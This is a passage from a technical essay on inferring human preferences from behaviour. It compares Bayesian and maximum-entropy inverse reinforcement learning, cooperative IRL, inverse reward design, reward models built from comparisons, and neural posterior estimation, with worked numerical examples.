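In the two-door example, after one choice of left, the sampler always accepts a move from $R_B$ to $R_A$. It accepts a move from $R_A$ to $R_B$ with probability $0.12/0.88$, or about 0.135. If it proposes the other reward function at every step, its long-run fraction of time at $R_A$ is $1/(1 + 0.135)$, or about 0.88, which matches the probability that Bayes' rule gave directly.

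In the original paper, Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the Boltzmann rule as a constant when they write the posterior, but it depends on the reward function and so does not cancel. Consider a third candidate, $R_C$, under which both doors are worth 10. It gives no reason to go left, and the full Boltzmann rule assigns left a probability of 0.5. Without the denominator, a choice of left gives $R_C$ a score of $e^{20}$ and $R_A$ a score of only $e^2$. The inference would therefore favour reward functions that are high everywhere unless the prior made them improbable. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the use of the exponential without the denominator ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Bajgar and colleagues include the denominator.

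Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL estimated their rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. Neither expert was exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the method tolerated at least some error in its likelihood. But when Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried the method on their own problems, it gave only a small, consistent improvement on the initial reward function, which they found mattered more than anything else.

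In their own version, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also give $\beta$ a prior and infer it along with the reward function. They draw each proposal from the priors, so whether it is accepted depends only on how well the old and new candidates predict the demonstrations. The likelihood depends on $\beta$ and the action values only through their product, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. The priors therefore determine how much of a person's consistency is attributed to strong preferences and how much to careful choice.

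They compared the resulting policies with those of the simulated demonstrators, on random decision problems and in mazes where a move succeeded only 70% of the time. The policies from their basic sampler consistently did better than the demonstrator on her own reward function, even when she was close to optimal. This is possible because random mistakes average out over many choices, and a planner that acts on the inferred reward need not repeat them. But all the demonstrators fit the model's assumption of Boltzmann rationality, so the tests don't show what happens when people's mistakes follow a pattern.

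### Maximum entropy

Ramachandran and Amir assign probabilities to single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign them to whole paths. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and they begin with a requirement that predicted paths should have the same features, on average, as the recorded ones. If taxi drivers cover 60% of their distance on main roads, so should the model's drivers. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which expresses no preference among paths beyond what the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

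$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^{\top}\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w^{\top}\phi(\tau')}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path with a higher reward is exponentially more so.

This is a likelihood, which the designer specifies without a prior. She then infers the single set of weights that makes the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference between the average features of the recorded paths and the average features the model predicts. This difference is zero at the maximum, so maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to matching the features.

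The Boltzmann rule and the maximum-entropy model can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, the driver either takes route 3 or turns onto a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The Boltzmann rule bases the probability of each turn on the best route it leads to. The two turns are tied, so route 3 gets a probability of 50% and the others get 25% each. These probabilities can change on the way back, where the junctions come in a different order. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. Its algorithm works backwards from the destination and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths available after each turn, so the turn that leads to two routes gets twice the weight.

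Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lane counts and turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations.

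| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann rule for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage over the Boltzmann rule was statistically significant but small. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all.

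If chance also affects where an action leads, the 2008 model needs an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each choice depend only on what the person has seen so far, not on chance events still to come. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

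### A person who knows the system is learning

The demonstrators so far act as though nobody is learning from them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a robot act in the same world and both know that the robot is learning. The designer describes their situation as a game. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot has only a prior over it, and learns by watching what the human does:

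$$P(\theta \mid h, a^H) \propto P(\theta \mid h)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid h, \theta)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the game before the human's latest action. Her policy $\pi^H$ gives the probability of that action for each $\theta$, so it is the likelihood.

In ordinary IRL, the designer fixes the likelihood in advance, for instance with the Boltzmann rule. In the CIRL game, a solution is a pair of policies that together maximise the expected reward, so the human's policy can take account of what the robot will learn from it. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee would make tea if she were alone. But if the robot is about to order a year's supply of drinks based on what she does, she might make one cup of each to show that she is almost indifferent. A robot that modelled her as an ordinary demonstrator would misread this choice. The designer of a CIRL system has to specify the prior, the possible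 rewards, the rules of the game and how the human will play it, and the robot infers $\theta$ while choosing its own actions.

### Comparisons and proxy rewards

Designers use the same form for evidence that is not a demonstration. The Bradley–Terry model, with which developers train reward models for language models from human comparisons, is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta = 1$:

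$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^- \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(x^+)}}{e^{R(x^+)} + e^{R(x^-)}} = \sigma\big(R(x^+) - R(x^-)\big)$$

If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer, the same as for the two doors. As with maximum-entropy IRL, training produces a single estimate of the scores and does not require an explicit prior.

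A reward function that someone has written by hand can also count as an observation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it in places without lava and never thinks to include lava in the reward. A robot that took her reward function literally might later drive straight into some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat what she wrote as a proxy, and assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

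$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\tau) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ holds the weights of the proxy, $w^*$ the weights she intends, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. The expectation is the true reward a robot would earn there by following the proxy. The formula is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action.

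Since the training environment has no lava, Alice's proxy is equally probable under a true reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it. Observing the proxy therefore doesn't change the prior's relative probabilities for these two rewards, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this posterior with a risk-averse planner, and in their simulations the robot drove around the lava. With the same posterior, a planner that used only the average reward might still have driven through it.

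### Why the form became standard

In IRL, the likelihood covers everything a person might do in every situation, but planning calculates most of it, so little has to be written down by hand. Suppose a commuter can take a quick road of 5 minutes or a river road of 8. One candidate reward function is −1 for each minute. Another also adds 4 for the view of the river. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann rule gives the river road a probability of 0.05 under the first reward and 0.73 under the second. If the prior is even and she takes the river road, the probability that she values the view rises from 0.5 to 0.94.

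On a day when roadworks add 6 minutes to the quick road, the same rule gives the river road a probability of 0.95 if the commuter cares only about time and more than 0.99 if she also likes the view. Taking the river road is now hardly evidence that she likes the view, and the posterior that she does is 51%. The designer only had to change one travel time, and the planner computed what each kind of commuter would do. In an inverse specification, the rule that maps behaviour to preferences would itself have to account for the roadworks correctly.

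Evidence of different kinds is also easy to combine. If demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, comparisons $\mathcal{C}$ and a proxy reward $\tilde{w}$ are independent given the true reward, then

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}, \tilde{w}) \propto P(R)\,P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(\mathcal{C} \mid R)\,P(\tilde{w} \mid R)$$

Suppose the commuter takes the river road on an ordinary day, is then asked to choose between two routes of equal length, and again picks the one by the river. The second choice has probability 0.98 if she values the view and 0.5 if she does not. The two choices can be combined without revising either likelihood. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives odds of about 30 to 1, which raises the posterior from 94% to 97%.

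The inferred reward can also be used in situations that nobody has demonstrated. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers' preferences do not depend on their destination. Each destination is a different planning problem, but the same weights apply to all of them, so the model could predict trips to places that were not in the training data. However, all of these trips were on the same road network. Ramachandran and Amir leave open how well an inferred reward would work if the learner's actions had different effects from the expert's.

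### Planning and normalising constants

The main drawback is the computation needed to connect the prior, which is defined over rewards, to the likelihood, which depends on action values. Computing action values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, and Bajgar and colleagues note that a sampler may have to do this thousands of times. PolicyWalk reduces the work by updating the old policy, but the amount of computation still rises steeply with the number of states.

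Their own sampler, ValueWalk, reverses the order. It proposes a set of action values and calculates the reward function that would produce them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This takes one pass through the possible next states, with no planning. The sampler evaluates the prior at the reward, correcting for the change of variables, and uses the action values directly in the Boltzmann likelihood. The specification is still generative, and only the order of the calculation has changed. Replacing the maximum with a soft version makes the calculation smooth, so the sampler can also follow the slope of the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes large moves that are still likely to be accepted.

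Bajgar and colleagues measured the time that each method needed to produce one effective sample, meaning one sample's worth of independent information, on square grids of increasing size:

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of about 13, and working with action values accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, where the samples were compared directly, the two methods gave matching posteriors.

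The posterior on that grid also shows why a full distribution can be worth computing. The expert headed for a corner that ended the episode and had a reward of 10. Some samples gave this corner a positive reward. Others gave it a mildly negative one, but only when other squares were negative too, because an expert might exit to escape worse squares. A single best guess would not have shown this second explanation.

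ValueWalk can also handle continuous states, as in balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. On three such tasks, it reached nearly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, an earlier method that fits an approximate posterior of a fixed shape. But training took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using ValueWalk partly to check how far faster approximations are from the true posterior.

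Normalising constants require additional computation. The sum in the Boltzmann rule is easy to compute with four actions, but it becomes an integral when actions are continuous. Bajgar and colleagues' simple grid over the actions would not work when each action has many dimensions. In maximum-entropy IRL, $Z(w)$ sums over all paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length, but working backwards from the destination avoids listing them.

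The normalizing constant is even harder to compute in inverse reward design, because it sums over every proxy reward that Alice might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find how a robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate this sum from a random sample of proxies or replace it with a sum over paths. In the second case, the robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as though she had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times.

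### Methods without a prior or a posterior

Several of the best-known methods state no prior or do not return a full posterior.

| Method | Prior over rewards | Link from reward to behaviour | What the designer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* | None stated | Behaviour is optimal | A set of rewards, then one chosen by a heuristic |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Yes | Boltzmann rule with fixed $\beta$ | A posterior over rewards |
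| Ziebart and colleagues | None stated | Path probability exponential in reward | One set of weights |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis | Yes | A distribution over policies for each reward | A joint posterior over rewards and policies |
| Cooperative IRL | Yes | The human's policy in a shared game | The robot's belief about $\theta$, and a policy for it |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes | Better proxies are exponentially more likely | A posterior over the intended reward |

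Omitting the prior is often a small departure from the standard form. Maximising the likelihood gives the same weights as maximising the posterior under a flat prior. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for error in the measured features adds a penalty on large weights to the maximum-entropy problem. This penalty has the same effect on the estimate as a Laplacian prior.

Other methods have no likelihood either. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose expected features match the expert's, which guarantees that it earns as much as the expert if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Maximum margin planning, which Ziebart and colleagues included in their taxi comparison, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a clear margin, and does not assign probabilities to routes. Neither method assigns probabilities to rewards, but both still use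 a forward model from rewards to behaviour. They propose a reward, plan the best behaviour under it and compare the result with the recordings.

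## Going directly from behaviour to preferences

A few methods seem to do without a forward model. They map behaviour directly to a reward function, or to probabilities for several reward functions. The numbers that define this mapping may come from a designer's judgement, from a simulation of people, or from records of real people whose preferences someone claims to know.

### Rules written by hand

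Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the *value learner*, an agent that starts out uncertain about its own utility function. It has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each one, conditional on everything the agent has done and observed. Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $h_{<k}$ the part that has happened so far. In slightly simplified notation, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

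$$\sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

$P_1$ predicts how the history will continue. $P_2$ gives the probability of each utility function given the completed history. The agent therefore scores each possible future by the utility functions it would then consider probable, which can give it a reason to gather evidence.

Suppose a system can serve a guest tea or serve nothing, and that tea is worth 1 if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't. The system expects 44% of guests to say "I like it" when asked. As before, $P_2$ gives the probability that she likes tea as 8/11 if she says "I like it" and 1/7 if she says "I don't"; it is 0.4 if she has said nothing. Without asking, the system serves nothing and scores 0, because tea has an expected value of −0.2. If it asks and she says "I like it", it serves tea, with an expected value of $8/11 - 3/11 = 5/11$. If she says "I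 don't", it serves nothing. Asking therefore has an expected value of $0.44 \times 5/11 = 0.2$, so the system asks.

$P_2$ has the form of an inverse specification, but Dewey does not say how to fill it in. He claims that the agent can learn any unknown utility function if its designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. The designers could calculate $P_2$ from a prior and a likelihood or write it by hand, and the formula would be the same. A handwritten table soon becomes too long, as it did with repeated reports about tea. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a million complete histories of ten steps.

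Another, less obvious problem with writing $P_2$ by hand is that the designer in effect writes a utility function by hand, which learning preferences was supposed to make unnecessary. Once $P_2$ and the candidates are fixed, the inner sum gives a single number for each history, so the agent maximises an ordinary utility function over histories. In the tea example, this function gives 5/11 for serving tea after "I like it" and −5/7 for serving it after "I don't".

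Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the same form to define a reward-function learning process $\rho$ as a conditional distribution $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ over reward functions, given a complete history $h_n$ of $n$ steps. They argue that anything we would informally call a reward-learning process must at least be able to produce these probabilities. Bayesian IRL meets this definition, but so does a process that ignores the history and chooses between reward functions by coin toss. Using the definition therefore does not require an inverse specification.

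Their running example does fill in the numbers. A child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer:

| Parent asked | Answer | Probability of the banker reward | Probability of the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Banker | 1 | 0 |
| Mother | Doctor | 0 | 1 |
| Father | Banker | 1 | 0 |
| Father | Doctor | 0 | 1 |

This is the rule "believe whatever people say", written out in full. Four rows are enough because the child asks only one question. If the child asked both parents and they disagreed, the rule would assign a probability of 1 to each career, so the designer would have to add a way to resolve the disagreement, such as keeping the first answer, keeping the latest, or counting answers if there are many. Keeping the latest makes sense if people correct their earlier mistakes, and counting makes sense if their mistakes are independent.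 To choose, she needs a view about how people come to say what they say, although that view won't appear in the finished rule.

The rule also needs a way to translate words into utility functions. For example, if a guest asks for "something warm", the designer has to decide whether soup would count.

Armstrong makes a more general version of this point in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, where he argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself and that almost all of the problem lies in how to update it. Updating it requires an assumption that connects observations to preferences, which he calls a bridging law. In cooperative IRL, the bridging law is that the human knows her true reward function and is noisily rational. A generative specification states its bridging law as a likelihood that readers can inspect and dispute, whereas a handwritten table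 spreads the law over all its entries, so a reader would have to reconstruct it.

### Networks trained on simulated people

A designer can also have a neural network learn the entries. She draws a reward function from a prior, simulates the behaviour of a person who has that reward, and repeats this many times. She then trains a network to recover the reward from the behaviour. Statisticians call this *neural posterior estimation*. It belongs to simulation-based inference, a family of methods that need only a simulator and never have to evaluate a likelihood formula. With $q_\phi(R \mid \mathcal{D})$ for the probability that the network gives to reward $R$ after seeing behaviour $\mathcal{D}$, the loss in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) becomes

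$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R),\; \mathcal{D} \sim P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)}\big[-\log q_\phi(R \mid \mathcal{D})\big]$$

The network is penalised whenever it gives a low probability to the reward that actually produced the behaviour. Adding and subtracting $\log P(R \mid \mathcal{D})$ inside the brackets splits the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\|\, q_\phi(R \mid \mathcal{D})\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[H\big(P(R \mid \mathcal{D})\big)\Big]$$

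$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. $H$ is the entropy of the posterior, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's output equals $P(R \mid \mathcal{D})$, the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the simulator's prior and likelihood.

Take 1,000 simulated guests, of whom 400 like tea, and let all of them tell the truth 80% of the time. On average, 440 of them say "I like it", and 320 of these do. If the network gives a probability $q$ that such a guest likes tea, its average loss on them is

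$$-\tfrac{8}{11}\log q - \tfrac{3}{11}\log(1-q)$$

This is about 0.70 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, with a minimum of 0.59 at $q = 8/11$. Nobody applied Bayes' rule or entered 8/11. But if the designer changes the simulator so that guests tell the truth only 60% of the time and retrains the network, the network's answer falls to 0.5. The specification is still generative, and the network only computes its consequences quickly.

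The speed comes from *amortised inference*. The designer runs the simulations and trains the network once, and each new person then requires a single pass through the network. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the same procedure for psychological models. One network condenses each simulated data set into a fixed number of summary statistics, and another turns these into a posterior over the model's parameters.

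Amortisation makes the specification harder to see and to change. *PriorGuide* (2025), which deals with changing the prior after training, points out that the simulated parameters come from a fixed training prior. Suppose the tea network is moved to a country where 70% of people like tea. Its answer of 8/11 is now too low. Correcting it requires knowing that the training prior was 0.4, which someone who has only the network does not know. The correction multiplies the odds of 8 to 3 by 3.5, the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, which gives a probability of 0.90.

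The architecture can also encode assumptions about people. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) uses networks whose output does not depend on the order of the observations, because the true posterior in its problems does not depend on it either. If a guest repeats her first answer out of politeness, the order of her answers matters, and such a network could not learn this however much simulated data it was trained on.

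As *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains, the network is also trained to be accurate only on average over the observations that the simulator generates. If simulated guests only say "I like it" or "I don't", training does not constrain the network's output for a real guest who says "only in the morning". The network would still return a number, whereas a designer applying Bayes' rule by hand would notice that her likelihood had no entry for this answer.

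IRL researchers seem to have made little use of neural posterior estimation. One likely obstacle is that simulating a person requires solving a planning problem for her reward, so generating the training set alone might take as much planning as a long run of PolicyWalk. This would be worthwhile only for a designer who wanted to infer the rewards of many people in similar environments.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) uses simulation without amortisation, for cases in which the learner sees only a summary of each path. For each candidate reward, the algorithm finds the optimal policy, simulates behaviour, and compares a summary of that behaviour with the recorded one. It uses the closeness of the two summaries in place of the likelihood. In a toy problem, this recovered the reward parameters about as well as the exact likelihood did, and considerably faster. It also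 produced a reasonable approximate posterior for a model of real computer users.

### Where the likelihood enters variational methods

AVRIL, one of the baselines for ValueWalk, comes from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to infer the preferences of doctors from medical records, where nobody can try out policies on patients and the dynamics are unknown. Their method uses variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q_\phi(R)$ and adjusts $\phi$ until the two are as close as possible. This is equivalent to maximising

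$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(R) \,\|\, P(R)\big)$$

The likelihood and the prior are both in plain view. Chan and van der Schaar use the Boltzmann likelihood, so in principle they need the action values for every reward that $q_\phi$ might produce. To avoid this, they train a second network, $Q_\theta$, to output action values directly. For each recorded step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, the two networks together maximise

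$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a)) \,\|\, P(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)$$

The quantity $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$ is the reward that the action values imply, and the last term favours agreement between the networks on this reward. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, notes that the first term no longer depends on the reward and that the last term restores the connection indirectly. At $\lambda = 0$, the recorded behaviour would not affect $q_\phi$, so the inferred distribution over rewards would be the prior.

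*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small changes to $\lambda$ can make AVRIL's posterior collapse to a point or revert to the prior, and that the original paper gives no guidance on choosing $\lambda$. It also reports that AVRIL's posterior does not seem to track the true one even on a simple grid. This 2026 paper presents a competing method, but the form of $q_\phi$ makes its criticism plausible. Chan and van der Schaar's network takes in a state and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward there. Separate bell curves for each state cannot represent a belief such as "this corner has a negative reward only if the other squares do too", which was part of the true posterior in the ValueWalk experiments.

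The network takes in states rather than whole records, so it amortises inference across situations but not across people. The designer has to train both networks again for each new doctor.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same objective to language models. The text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action. In the version that learns from example texts, the first term is the log-probability of each token under a Boltzmann policy, which is also the objective of ordinary fine-tuning on those texts. The version that learns from comparisons raises the probability of texts that annotators chose and lowers that of texts they rejected.

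Cai and colleagues describe their method as modelling the reward of each text directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. "Directly" here refers to what the reward is attached to, and their derivation still starts with a likelihood. It multiplies the likelihood of the chosen texts given the reward, $P(\mathcal{D}^+ \mid R)$, by the probability that a person with that reward would not have produced the rejected ones. They report better results than Bradley–Terry training, which would support this particular likelihood but not a specification without one.

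*MAVRL* (2026), which learns one reward function from several types of human feedback, also keeps $P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)$ in its training objective, along with a term that pulls the result towards the prior. In all of these methods, a designer who thinks people make a different kind of mistake knows to change $P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)$.

### A supervised method without reward labels

In *CWAE-IRL*, which Kusari (2019) calls a supervised approach to IRL, the supervision comes from the next state. Ordinary supervised learning would need the true rewards, but Kusari's training data contain only states and actions. An encoder network takes in a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a distribution for a hidden number that he interprets as the reward. A decoder network then tries to reconstruct the next state from the state, the action and a sample of the hidden number. The loss penalises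 reconstruction errors, and also penalises the hidden number's distribution for straying too far from a standard normal distribution.

However, once the state and action are given, the next state does not depend on what the person wants, which is why the transition factors cancelled out of Bayes' rule. Kusari's loss takes the action as given and has no term for why the person chose it. In his grid environment, each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction, so the hidden number would be most useful if it encoded which way the agent slipped.

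Kusari reports that the method recovered the original rewards on a ten-by-ten grid, where Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL failed completely, but this result rests on a visual comparison of reward maps. In a pendulum task, the mean error stayed close to zero, though large errors in opposite directions would also average to nearly zero. There is also no reason in the loss why the hidden number should be a preference, so the results would need replication before anyone relied on them.

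### Records of people with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do train on reward labels. They assume a data set in which each task has some recorded behaviour and a set of states with their true rewards. One network condenses the behaviour into a description of the task, and another uses this description to predict the reward of any state $s$. Training minimises the error of the prediction:

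$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N)) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The labelled states can include ones that a robot will meet later but that the person never visited in the recordings.

This approach does not require anyone to write down how preferences lead to behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues motivate it partly by noting that people often communicate goals through actions that do not achieve them, such as gestures. A person who points at a shelf gets no closer to having the object, so a planner would assign the gesture no value. A network trained on enough gestures paired with goals can learn what the gestures mean. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method does as well on average as any method could. In experiments, it came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour and also worked on simulated robot-arm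 tasks.

The proof assumes that behaviour and rewards follow the same joint distribution in use as in training. Suppose experimenters ask half of their participants to fetch tea and half to fetch coffee, and that 60% of the people who want tea wave vaguely towards the cupboard, as do 30% of those who want coffee. The network learns that a wave means tea with a probability of 67%. In an office where only 10% of people want tea, the correct figure is 18%, but the network still returns 67%. By assigning the tasks evenly, the experimenters set the network's prior to 50%, perhaps without realising it.

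A designer with the same data could instead learn the forward direction. Shah and colleagues, whose 2019 benchmark Schwarzer and colleagues use, trained a network to predict a person's policy from her reward function, then searched for the reward that best explained a new person's policy. In the office, a forward model of waving would still be correct, and only the prior would need to change. But learning a forward model well may take more data, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that Shah's version works only in small environments with a finite list of states.

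The best prediction under squared error is the average reward given the behaviour, not a distribution over rewards. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to simulation, illustrates the problem with a thrown ball that lands 13 metres away. The throw may have been low or high but not in between, so the evidence rules out the average of the two angles. The average reward is enough for a planner that maximises expected reward, but not for a risk-averse one like the robot that avoided lava.

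### The problem of labels

In the studies that Schwarzer and colleagues cite, the labels come from tasks with known rewards. The experimenter either tells participants what to aim for or assumes something uncontroversial, such as that drivers do not want to hit obstacles. A participant who pursues an assigned goal for an hour may make different mistakes than when she pursues her own goals for years. An experimenter also cannot assign her a preference about her career or family and then observe what she does.

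The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want, but a stated preference is another observation. Suppose, as before, that 40% of guests like tea and that guests report their taste truthfully 80% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of those who like tea accept a cup when someone offers one, and so do 30% of those who don't. The probability that a guest who accepts likes tea is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

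If a designer trains a network on acceptances, with the guests' reports as labels, its output will approach a different number. If reports and acceptances are independent given a guest's taste, the share of accepting guests who say they like tea is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The network learns to predict what guests will say, so more data will only bring its output closer to 0.6.

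She can correct this if she knows how truthful the guests are. If they are truthful 80% of the time, the corrected figure is $(0.6 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 2/3$. If they are truthful 90% of the time, it is 0.625. But the guests' truthfulness is a likelihood, so correcting the labels requires half of a generative specification. If polite guests both accept tea they dislike and then praise it, the errors are no longer independent and she needs a more detailed likelihood.

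Other sources of labels have the same problem. An expert who watches a recording and judges what the person wanted is inferring the preference, and a network trained on her judgements learns to reproduce her inferences. People may be better informed when they later judge their own earlier choices, but those judgements are still reports. *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses open problems in learning values from labelled training data.

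Even perfect labels would cover only part of what people want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never done anything that shows this. Statistical methods can fill some of these gaps. Spotify predicts fairly well whether someone will like a band she has never heard, because many similar listeners have heard it. But such methods have no similar cases to learn from when the preference concerns an unprecedented catastrophe.

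His own solution is to infer values from other values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, we can infer that she values the vaccine, even with no record of how she has behaved towards vaccines. If flu has a value of −10 for her and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%, being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her. This again relies on a forward model, in this case a model of how people derive some preferences from others. It also depends on what Miriam believes, which an observer would have to infer too.

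### Asking a language model

A language model can say directly what someone probably wants. A user describes the woman who walked to the closed café and asks what she wanted, and the model assigns probabilities to "coffee", "a walk" and so on. Nobody specified a prior over her preferences or a likelihood for her walk. The probabilities come from training on human writing, including many passages in which people explain one another's behaviour, and from later training on human feedback.

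Most of those passages are someone's inference or report, so the problem of labels remains. Fiction is an exception. When a novelist writes that her heroine longs to leave and then has her pack a suitcase, the label is correct because the novelist decided it. But the novelist also invented the behaviour, so the pair reflects her idea of how people act. She resembles the simulator in neural posterior estimation, except that nobody can inspect her assumptions or generate new examples from her under different ones.

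In *GRACE* (2025), a language model proposes reward functions that would account for a set of demonstrations, and an evolutionary search revises them over many rounds. *GRACE* reports recovering rewards with high accuracy in BabyAI, an artificial grid environment where the true task reward is available for comparison. An agent sometimes failed to learn the task from a recovered reward until the developers told the language model to add intermediate rewards for progress. The experiment shows that language models can help find rewards for tasks that a programmer defined, but it provides little evidence about preferences that nobody has defined.

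A designer can also use a language model in the generative direction. The designer asks it how probable the walk would be if the woman wanted coffee, how probable it would be if she wanted exercise, and how common each wish is, then combines the answers by Bayes' rule. Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian inverse planning when the likelihood comes from a model of planning. The result can differ from the model's direct estimate of what the woman wanted. For the tea guest, a language model might estimate that 40% of people like tea and that 80% are truthful, which implies a probability of 0.73 that a guest who says "I like it" does like tea, yet give 0.9 when asked directly. At least one of its answers would then be wrong, but the disagreement wouldn't show which. Testing which method is more accurate requires people whose goals are known, so the test has to use assigned tasks or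 invented characters.

### Telling a direct specification from a direct computation

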